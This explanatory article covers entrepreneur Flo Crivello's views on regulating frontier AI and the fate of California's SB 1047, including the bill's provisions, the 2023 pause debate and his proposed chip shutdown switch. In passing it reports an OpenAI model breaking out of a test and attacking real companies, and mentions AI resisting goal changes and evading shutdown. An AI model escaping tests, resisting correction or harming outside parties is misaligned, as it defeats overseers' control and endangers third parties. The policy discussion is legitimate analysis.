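# Flo Crivello's Case for Regulating Frontier AI and the Dispute over California's SB 1047

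## Flo Crivello, Lindy and what SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have put legal safety duties on the developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. It dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the startup world opposed the bill, but in June 2024 Flo Crivello, the founder and chief executive of the AI company Lindy, welcomed the debate it had opened, though he did not endorse its details.

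### Crivello and Lindy

Crivello started at Uber as a software engineer. According to Product School's *Florent Crivello*, a speaker profile, he worked on the driver app, ran a program that paid gig workers to charge the company's bikes and scooters, and in 2018 was a founding member of Uber Works, a staffing business. The profile lists him as head of product, while the biography attached to Crivello (2025), in *AI in CRM Guide*, lists him as "product manager". He then founded Teamflow, which sold a virtual office to remote teams. According to SaaS Club's *Lindy founder Flo Crivello on finding product market fit*, he raised over $50 million, but growth went flat once the pandemic ended, and he laid off two-thirds of the staff and turned the company toward AI. That led to Lindy in 2023. De Novellis (2023), in *FF Rising Stars*, reports that Lindy raised $50 million from Menlo, Coatue and others,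 which is probably the money raised for Teamflow.

Lindy sells AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its first product was a personal assistant for calendars, email and meeting notes, and it later let customers build their own agents without writing code. According to AI Engineer's *AI assistants and workflow automation*, the current version works inside the chat program Slack, connects to services such as Gmail and HubSpot, and needs a named person's approval before it sends an email or updates a ticket.

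Lindy builds software on other companies' models and does not train frontier models itself. Chroma's interview *Flo Crivello on Building Lindy.AI* (May 2024) places Lindy's agents in a new class of programs built on large language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT. SB 1047 put nearly all of its duties on companies that train frontier models, so the bill would have affected Lindy mostly through its model suppliers.

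### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) classed a new model as a "covered model" if it met two tests. Its training had to use more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and that computing had to cost more than $100 million, by the developer's reasonable estimate, at average cloud prices when training began.

No model of the time seems to have qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis from June, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the necessary computing. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. Once computing became cheaper than that, a model trained with the same number of operations would fall below the dollar threshold, and the law would not cover it. From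 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar threshold, which would otherwise have risen with inflation.

A separate threshold would have applied to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to change what it does. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on that computing. This mattered most for models with open weights, whose developers release the trained numbers so that anyone can run and alter them. A startup that downloaded such a model and spent $2 million adapting it would have had no developer duties under the bill. Neither would a company that only built a product on a covered model, as Lindy does.

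If someone fine-tuned a model using less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the original developer would have remained responsible for it, and the Assembly committee was not sure the developer could bear that responsibility. OpenAI had reported that its models begin to change their behavior after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated this at about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, compared with 13 trillion for training GPT-4, a leaked figure that may be unreliable. The bill's threshold would have allowed far more fine-tuning than that before responsibility shifted.

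### What a developer had to do

The bill's duties all concerned a short list of "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; that much harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if its conduct would be a crime for a person; and other harms of similar severity. The list excluded bias, job losses, ordinary deepfakes and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It therefore covered both misuse risk, the danger that people deliberately use AI to do serious harm, and the danger of a model slipping out of human control. The Assembly committee went further and presented the bill as oversight against existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization.

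Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and have a way to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The state attorney general could ask for the full version.

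Before anyone used the model for more than training, testing or legal compliance, SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or put it to use. The company would have made that judgment itself, without advance approval from any official, and the attorney general could have challenged it in court.

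Other duties would have continued for as long as the model was in use. The developer would have had to review its safeguards every year, send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. From January 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

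The shutdown provision caused alarm among open-source developers, who feared that the bill would require a remote off switch in models they gave away. The final definition covered only training runs and copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to be able to stop an open model that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own machines.

Under the bill's whistleblower provisions, a covered developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the rules. The protection also applied when an employee reported a critical risk from a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover, even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks counted as employees.

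The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages and court orders. Developers could have been fined only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

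The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to record the identity of any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask about the purpose, and be able to shut the work down. The rule covered clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. SB 1047 also ordered a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to machines they could not afford, but the plan depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

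### How the bill changed during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the introduction on 7 February to the final text on 3 September. The table compares three stages. Its first column relies on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the lightly revised text of 20 March, and on MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, which compares the original bill with the amendments of 5 June. A second round of amendments followed on 20 June, after the Assembly committee's hearing.

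| | Early version (introduced 7 February, revised 20 March) | After the June amendments (5 and 20 June) | After the August amendments (19 and 22 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuning threshold | None | 25% of the original computing (5 June), then 3 × 10^25 FLOP (20 June) | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
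| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes | Kept on 5 June, abolished on 20 June | None |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Same division, under a five-member board from 20 June | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member board |
| False certification | Perjury | Perjury | No perjury provision |
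| Outside audits | Optional accreditation | Mandatory from 2028 (20 June) | Every year from 2026 |

Developers could claim the exemption in the third row by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous capabilities. This meant assessing a model that did not exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, agreed that the exemption was confusing and had it removed.

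Most of the August changes made the bill milder. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, replaced a phrase that some had read as a demand for guarantees. The amendments removed fines in cases without actual harm or imminent danger, along with a rule that would have made developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices. They also specified that a developer was responsible for a modified model only if the developer's own work had materially enabled the harm, which eased the fine-tuning problem somewhat. But they also made the audit date two years earlier and required developers to publish their protocols.

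Crivello's known remarks on the bill date from June. At that time, the bill still included a dedicated regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and it did not yet have the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, so he was reacting to a harsher bill than the one Newsom received.

### Supporters and opponents

Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, supported it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes Hinton asking for "legislation with real teeth". Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support, and eventually Anthropic, one of the companies it would have regulated, did too. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggested amendments,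 and quoted its view that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs".

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce and the main technology trade associations did too. Opposition also came from outside industry. CalChamber (2024) listed letters from the senior Democrat on the US House science committee and from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California.

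Y Combinator, the best-known program for funding and training new startups, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, both opposed SB 1047. More than 130 founders signed a letter against it. Startups get their money and much of their advice from firms like these, so a founder who spoke well of the bill was disagreeing with many of his peers and with people he might one day ask for funding.

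Others in the AI industry also supported the bill, though. The Assembly committee's June list of supporters includes AI startups such as Elicit, which makes research software, and General Agents. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Newsom to sign the bill, even though some of their employers had publicly opposed it.

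### The votes and the veto

The bill passed easily at every stage. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which reproduces the official history, lists votes of 32–1 in the Senate on 21 May, 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August, and 30–9 in the Senate on the final amended text on 29 August. Wiener's office announced the Assembly result as 49–15 on the day of the vote. The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

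In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

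The first objection implies that the bill covered too few models, and the second that it required too much of the ones it did cover. The first is partly right about the final text, since the agency that could have adjusted the computing threshold had no power over the $100 million floor, and the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. The second is harder to reconcile with the list of critical harms. The bill regulated what a model could do, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability whether its owner sells it for medical research or for writing marketing emails.

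Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence. He asked a group of researchers led by Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to work out new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup with $230 million in funding.

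## How Crivello moved from opposing a pause to backing regulation

In March 2023, fifteen months before he welcomed the debate over SB 1047, Crivello argued that AI companies should not pause training of larger models, even for six months. He already thought AI might end humanity, but he later changed his mind about what governments should do about it. Someone can think AI is dangerous and still oppose a pause, or want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so the table covers these four questions separately. Most of the evidence comes from Crivello's conversations with Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release.

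| | Is AI dangerous? | Pause training? | Regulate frontier AI? | Particular measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes, a 5 to 10 percent existential risk | No | Distrusted the idea | Did not back the pause letter |
| November 2023 | Yes | Feasible, but he did not propose it | Yes, preferably through chips | Called Biden's executive order a good first step |
| June 2024 | Yes | Not yet | Yes, urgently | Welcomed the debate on SB 1047; leaned toward support, according to Labenz |
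| July 2026 | Yes | No known view | Yes | Wanted to ban Chinese models |

### The pause debate of March 2023

In an open letter that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio and Musk. Crivello debated it on 31 March with Labenz and Anton Troynikov, of the database company Chroma, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*.

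Troynikov doubted that the technology was inherently dangerous. Crivello opposed the pause too, but he put existential risk at "perhaps as much as 5 or 10%" and said he had considered signing. He took seriously the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for two decades, that any intelligent agent will try to stay alive, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals, whatever those goals are. Crivello's main objection to safety researchers was that they confused how a model learns with the goals it pursues. Developers train GPT-4 to predict the next fragment of text, but it does not steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict.

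He opposed the pause mostly because he thought it would not work. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had spent twenty years on safety without any breakthrough that Crivello could see, so he doubted six more months would produce one. He also argued that China would not stop. Chipmakers and data-center builders would presumably carry on, so when the pause ended the labs could jump straight to the models they would otherwise have built by then. He thought a sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress.

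He also doubted that a pause would end on time. He compared it to American airport security, which he described as a temporary response to terrorism that left travelers taking their shoes off forever. He thought a six-month pause would stretch to twelve months and then twenty-four, until a random Russian lab built the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

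Crivello said he cared only about getting the first AGI right. That system might then carry out what safety researchers call a pivotal act, a drastic step that keeps anyone else from building a dangerous one. He suggested airstrikes on the chipmaker Nvidia, or a change to the Linux operating system that would stop computers from multiplying matrices, the basic calculation in AI models. OpenAI was in the lead, and he believed its chief executive, Sam Altman, meant well. He preferred Altman to Musk or China.

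Crivello's optimism only makes sense if the first AGI stops the rest, as he hoped. He compared building AGI to Russian roulette with one bullet and a thousand chambers, but he had also said that one AGI would quickly become a million. At odds of one in a thousand, fifty pulls of the trigger carry about a 5 percent risk of death, and a million would almost certainly be fatal.

Labenz thought that a risk of 5 to 10 percent was reason enough to sign the letter. "I think you should be signing," he told Crivello. But the size of the risk doesn't settle whether to pause, because a pause could raise the risk as well as lower it. A pause that cut a 5 percent risk of extinction to 4.95 percent would save about four million lives in expectation, and one that raised the risk by the same amount would lose about four million. The two men disagreed about whether a pause would lower the risk or raise it.

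Labenz had good answers to this. He argued that researchers had spent most of those twenty years without anything like GPT-4 to study, so their failure was weak evidence of what they could do now. He thought perhaps five organizations could train a larger model within six months, and if their leaders agreed to wait, the government would not have to step in. He also doubted that anyone could predict what China would do, since it had recently gone from total Covid lockdown to none over a weekend.

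Labenz also pointed to a test in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which models had to judge whether someone who took a bet at excellent odds and lost had been right to take it. Models had been getting worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Labenz concluded that nobody could say what the next model would be able to do. Crivello agreed that GPT-4 did not prepare anyone for GPT-5, an odd concession given that he was arguing for going straight ahead.

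Crivello repeatedly raised the precedent that even a voluntary pause would set. He agreed when co-host Erik Torenberg quipped that bringing in the government to solve a problem leaves you with two problems. But near the end, he said that if he ran a lab and his safety team asked for six months, his answer would depend on whether they had a roadmap for using the time. This suggests he might have supported a pause that came with a research plan.

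### Biden's executive order and the chip switch

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) described it as requiring industry to develop safety and security standards. Developers would have to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and share their test results. SB 1047 later used the same figure. Crivello reacted to the order that week in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety*.

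Crivello was "pleasantly surprised" by President Biden's executive order on AI. He had expected elderly politicians to demand a report from anyone who installed Microsoft Office in an AI, but they measured computing power instead, which he thought made sense. He called the order "a step in the right direction", though he stressed that it was not a law and expected researchers to find loopholes, such as using better algorithms to get more out of the same computing power. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025, a decision that Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025) discussed on Lawfare's podcast.

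Crivello wanted a much stronger measure than reports or SB 1047's shutdown rule. He proposed putting a small receiver in every H100, Nvidia's main data-center processor at the time, so that a central authority could shut them all down at once if an AI system went rogue. Ideally, the shutdown would be automatic. He saw no technical obstacle in principle, because a GPS receiver costs about a dollar and picks up signals from space. Laptops and phones would keep working because they did not contain H100s.

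Neither Crivello nor Labenz knew of much technical research on how to build such a switch. Crivello conceded that a superintelligent system might hack the chips or the satellites first, and that phones would eventually be as powerful as an H100, so the switch would give safety researchers only a few more years. A single switch for the world's AI chips would also be an obvious target for hackers and hostile governments, a problem he did not address.

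Labenz then raised the popular alternative of leaving model development alone and regulating how people use the models, for example through medical rules for medical AI. Crivello rejected it. He argued that nobody restricts the sale of forks, but a government would be mad to sell enriched uranium to anyone and ban only the making of bombs, and that AI was becoming more like uranium. Regulating applications would also be difficult in practice, because thousands of startups build them and any kid in a garage can do the same. The advanced chips, by contrast, depend on a handful of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.

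Lindy is one of those application companies, so the approach he preferred would have spared it some paperwork. That benefit doesn't make the argument wrong, and a switch that shut down the world's AI chips would also have shut down Lindy.

By November he had also dropped some of his objections from March. He now thought the United States and China could reach an agreement, because a small number of players who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate. If they couldn't agree, Washington could withhold Nvidia's chips from China. Controlling chips would also address his earlier worry that computing power would pile up during a pause. He still did not propose a pause, but he said that even a complete halt to progress in chips would not derail civilization.

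He had not become much more pessimistic about the odds. He expected things to go well, but said that even a 10 percent chance of everyone dying, the top of his range from March, was worth worrying about. He thought time was short and gave AGI a better than even chance of arriving in two to eight years. The Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, appears to have broadcast the same conversation, including Crivello's case for regulation, as its *Special*.

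### What he said about SB 1047

Crivello and Labenz's next conversation, *Feeling the AGI with Flo Crivello*, came in June 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution, after SB 1047 had passed the Senate. They mostly discussed *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI within a few years and a race with China to build it. Crivello had been losing sleep over the essay.

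He brought up the California bill himself while arguing that it was time to prepare for AGI, but he praised the debate over it rather than its contents. "Whatever you think of the specifics of the bill," he said, the debate in California was "exactly the kind of conversation that needs to happen right now".

Labenz later asked Crivello what should be done, mentioning SB 1047 and saying that it did not seem to demand very much. Crivello responded with other measures, including an end to open releases of model weights and a "Manhattan project for alignment" (alignment means making AI do what its developers and users intend). The project would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government might also make companies spend a dollar on alignment for every dollar they spent on training. He did not expect any of this to happen. "If the kind of California bill that you just mentioned cannot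 pass," he said, these measures would not pass either, and he thought serious regulation would probably have to wait for a catastrophe. He seems to have seen SB 1047 as one of the easier measures to ask for.

Labenz gave the plainest statement of support in his introduction to the episode. He said that he and Crivello were longtime libertarians who knew regulation could do unexpected harm, but that the leading labs seemed unable to regulate themselves. He said of SB 1047, "we are both inclined to support it as a starting point".

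Labenz was in a good position to know, since Crivello's June 2025 appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, for *Living Lindy*, was his sixth. But the cautious words "inclined" and "starting point" are Labenz's, not Crivello's. At most, Crivello leaned toward the bill. He wanted lawmakers to act and thought this was roughly the right kind of action, but he did not defend or criticize any specific provision. Lindy is not known to have backed the bill either. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a message from the bill's supporters, names Imbue, Magic.Dev and Notion as examples of startups that did, but does not give a full list.

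Crivello still was not asking for a pause. Labenz expected he might start calling for one after GPT-5. Crivello compared the situation to a pile of laundry detergent that produces more gold the more you add, until at some unknown size it blows up the Earth. He was comfortable with another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing, but not a million-fold one. Since GPT-5 was coming anyway and governments are slow, he wanted them to start work on rules for the generation after next.

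### Regulation as a last resort

Crivello never came to like regulation. "I'm a libertarian," he said in the November 2023 episode, explaining that he had seen cartels and captured regulators at work while at Uber. He borrowed the economist Mancur Olson's idea that some groups will fight for a bigger slice of the pie even if the fight shrinks the pie. He expected such groups to get involved in AI regulation and 90 percent of it to go wrong, but he still thought regulation was worth it because human extinction might be at stake.

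In June 2024 he was blunter, saying "I hate the state. I hate regulation" before describing regulation as a last resort. He said Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent ten or fifteen years looking for a way to solve alignment without involving the government, and had given up. Crivello was now arguing that regulation was urgent from much the same record of failure he had used in March 2023 to call a pause pointless. In between, he had lost faith that well-meaning companies would handle the problem themselves.

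This argument is incomplete, because bad regulation is only worth having if it still reduces the danger. Crivello had made the same point against the pause when he said that the cure did not address the disease. He did explain how the chip switch might reduce the danger, but he never explained how SB 1047 might.

### After the veto

Crivello has said little in public about later AI bills. The show notes for *Agents @ Work*, Latent Space's October 2024 interview with him, list SB 1047 and a chapter on balancing AI safety with business innovation. Beyond that interview, there is no known post, signed letter or statement by him on the veto or on SB 53, the narrower AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2025. The California State Senate published an endorsement of SB 53 from another startup founder, Steve Newman, who said it would provide information about the technology's risks.

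In July 2026, Crivello said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate* that he wanted the United States to ban Chinese models. By then Lindy ran entirely on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He argued that Chinese labs copied American models for a fraction of their development cost, that censorship made the Chinese products propaganda tools, and that these models were starting to run parts of the American economy. He still called himself a libertarian but thought protecting American AI companies was a legitimate aim of national security policy.

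A ban would have hurt Lindy, since by his estimate DeepSeek's cheapest model cost about a hundredth as much as the American alternative. He said he could not give it up while his competitors were free to use it. That makes the proposal hard to dismiss as self-interest, but it rests on concerns about cheap copying and propaganda, while his earlier ones rested on the risk of extinction. He was still as worried about extinction as ever. An OpenAI model had just broken out of a test and attacked real companies, and he said that AGI had arrived and that "we've not figured out alignment".

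Labenz objected that American labs had also trained their models on other people's work without consent, and that they hardly needed protection. Crivello conceded the second point. Labenz suggested audits and insurance instead of a ban, with higher premiums for companies that used less trustworthy models. Crivello was open to that, but he thought no company had a reason to pay for cleaning up a Chinese model that everyone could then use. He proposed "something like an FAA for AI", modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft, to decide which models were fit for use in America. SB 1047 would have left that decision to developers.

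## Crivello's argument that AI companies need outside rules

Crivello made his case for regulation in pieces during the June 2024 conversation with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. It can be arranged into six premises, four about the danger and two about why companies and legislatures won't deal with it in time by default. He thought most people never weighed these premises because they heard plausible AI warnings alongside ones that sound far-fetched. He compared this to being shown good evidence that a killer is coming to your house tomorrow, then being told that a shark tornado is coming too. You would probably dismiss both warnings. He thought talk of superintelligence taking over the universe had led people to dismiss much plainer warnings about crime and sabotage.

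### 1. AI gives dangerous people the ability they lack

Crivello credited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, with the point that very few people both want to commit mass murder and have the skills for it. Education is much of the reason, because it socializes people and gives them better things to do with their time. Exceptions like the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who sent bombs through the mail, are so rare that people remember them for decades. AI weakens this protection by giving people the skills without the education. Crivello was excited about the same effect in business, where he expected a 17-year-old with thousands of AI workers to match the marketing power of Coca-Cola.

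Crivello understood why people doubted that an AI would go rogue, but not how anyone could doubt that people would misuse one. A skeptic can accept that people would misuse AI and still doubt that a lack of ability is the main thing stopping them. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment, laboratory practice and a way to avoid getting caught, and a chatbot supplies little of that. The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, which happen entirely on computers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes current models as able to find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with minimal human input.

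### 2. Defenders will adopt AI more slowly than attackers

Of the possible cyberattacks, Crivello worried most about one on the power grid. Without power, phones, banks and the transport that brings food to cities would also fail. The hackers would bring the grid down again each time engineers restored it, perhaps for months. He called this bad but not existential.

People usually told Crivello that AI would defend the grid too. He replied that a technology does not have to help attackers and defenders equally, and that even if AI helped defenders more, they would be slower to use it. He thought hackers in Russia might adopt AGI years before Bank of America and the California utility PG&E. He said he had not heard a good rebuttal.

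One rebuttal is that AI companies can give defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write attacks that use them. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic held it back from the public and shared it with the government and a select group of technology companies and financial institutions, so those institutions had it before the hackers in Russia did.

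Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck concluded in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) that access to frontier models was, for now, helping defenders more than attackers. He found that the number of published software flaws grew by 45 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were using grew by only 10 percent. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, and attackers have ignored nearly all of them.

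That evidence is weaker than it looks. Garrity's AI-found flaws are ones that researchers reported, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to say so. The percentage is also low partly because people now report so many flaws, but the damage depends on how many of them attackers use. In *Google*, an article on that company's security research, Greig (2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly pace about two-thirds higher. Attackers also sped up in Garrity's own figures, where the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

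Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI less to discover new flaws than to work out from published fixes what was broken and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Crivello expected defenders to lose this kind of contest. In one case from February, an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. By comparison, organizations take a median of 43 days to patch, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, a summary of Verizon's 2026 breach report. The summary also reports that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the federal list of those under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

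AI companies have also found it much easier to discover flaws than to get them fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked just 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the preceding two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. These numbers exaggerate the problem because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair their own software without reporting it there, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had checked only about 6,000 of the first 29,000 candidates. AI can't reliably do the repairs yet, either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk,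 Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models patch six serious flaws and found that the models seldom produced a complete fix without breaking something else.

Crivello was right that defenders would lag, but nothing like his months-long blackout has happened. His choice of Bank of America also looks wrong, since the largest institutions are the most likely to get early access and to have the staff to use it. Smaller ones have a harder time. In November the European Central Bank warned that AI could favor attackers over banks, partly because banks have unequal access to advanced models (EconoTimes, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks*, 2026).

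### 3. Precaution does not require certainty

Crivello argued that nobody demands proof beyond doubt before preparing for a pandemic or a nuclear war. If well-informed people see some chance of something terrible, he thought, it is worth spending a few billion dollars preparing for it. He did not think it mattered much when AGI arrived, because companies and governments routinely plan for risks 15 or 20 years away, which was the longest he thought AGI could take.

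People can justify almost any measure as a precaution if the disaster they imagine is large enough. Pandemic planners have past outbreaks to study, and climate scientists have temperature records. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so a figure like 5 percent is a personal judgment, while the burdens of a law are real. Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter*, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 because it failed their test of "being grounded in evidence". That test is fair if it means asking for some reason to believe that the law would help, but unreasonable if it means waiting for the catastrophe.

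The illustrative calculation for the pause also applies to a law. If a law cut a 5 percent risk of death for 8 billion people by a hundredth, it would avert 4 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk at only 1 percent but expects the law to remove a tenth of it would estimate that it averts 8 million, twice as many.

The case for a bill therefore depends on what the bill would do as well as on the danger. Crivello himself raised this objection to the pause in 2023, but his June 2024 argument is almost entirely about the danger.

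### 4. The leading experts agree

Crivello said that the three or five most cited AI researchers were all raising the alarm. He complained that skeptics used to point out that experts weren't worried, then stopped mentioning the experts when they changed their minds. He wanted to treat these "deniers" like climate change deniers, politely ignoring them and moving on to policy.

The dispute over SB 1047 makes that hard to accept. Fortune (2024) listed Hinton and Bengio among the bill's supporters, but the critics included Li, Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio and has dismissed fears of extinction for years, so any short list of leading experts that omits him looks chosen to fit the argument.

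Stoica and his cosignatories, however, opposed the bill while saying they favored thoughtful regulation, and a researcher could be very worried about AI and still expect SB 1047 to do more harm than good. The split is therefore better evidence that experts disagreed about the remedy than about the danger. Climate is also a poor comparison, because climate scientists agree about warming they have already measured, while AI researchers are arguing about systems that nobody has built.

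Crivello did not need a consensus. If precaution does not require certainty, it does not require unanimity either. Serious worry from two of the field's founders is a good enough reason to look into the matter, though not to ignore everyone else.

### 5. Competing companies cannot restrain themselves

Crivello's example was OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. By June 2024 the team had broken up, and Crivello believed its members had left because the company never kept the promise.

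Crivello was sure that OpenAI's leaders had meant what they said and that they worried about safety. He had watched Uber hire about 800 people a month, and he recognized the same chaos at OpenAI. But he also thought OpenAI was acting rationally when it put its computing power into better models, since that was how it would beat Google and Anthropic. If even well-meaning leaders behave this way, replacing them won't help, so he concluded that companies need an "external forcing function". Removing China as a competitor would not help much either. He said automating all knowledge work would be cheap at $10 trillion, so investors would fund the race anyway.

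The obvious counterexample is Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos, its most capable model, because it was worried about misuse. No law required it to do so. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had also let a Commerce Department center examine their models before release.

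But Anthropic's restraint did not bind other companies. Kahn reported that by late May OpenAI had a model almost as capable and was offering it to a less restricted group of partners. By then Anthropic's restraint was not entirely voluntary, since the White House had reportedly blocked it from giving more companies access. One company can hold back while it is ahead, but its restraint does little good once competitors catch up.

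A more difficult objection is that the same reasoning applies to governments. If OpenAI cannot slow down because of Google, the US government may feel unable to slow down because of China, and a law that binds only American companies would not end that race. Crivello's argument therefore supports an international agreement better than it supports a state law. He said in 2023 that he thought an agreement with China was possible, which helps his case, but by his own account Chinese companies would join the race just as American ones had.

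### 6. Lawmaking has to start a model generation early

Crivello wanted work on rules to begin before GPT-5 arrived, partly because governments move slowly. SB 1047 took more than seven months to get from introduction to veto. He also thought waiting would make restraint harder, because once a model can do the work of a doctor or a lawyer, someone will point out that a slightly bigger one might cure cancer. And he expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take only one to four years, because AGI could do AI research itself.

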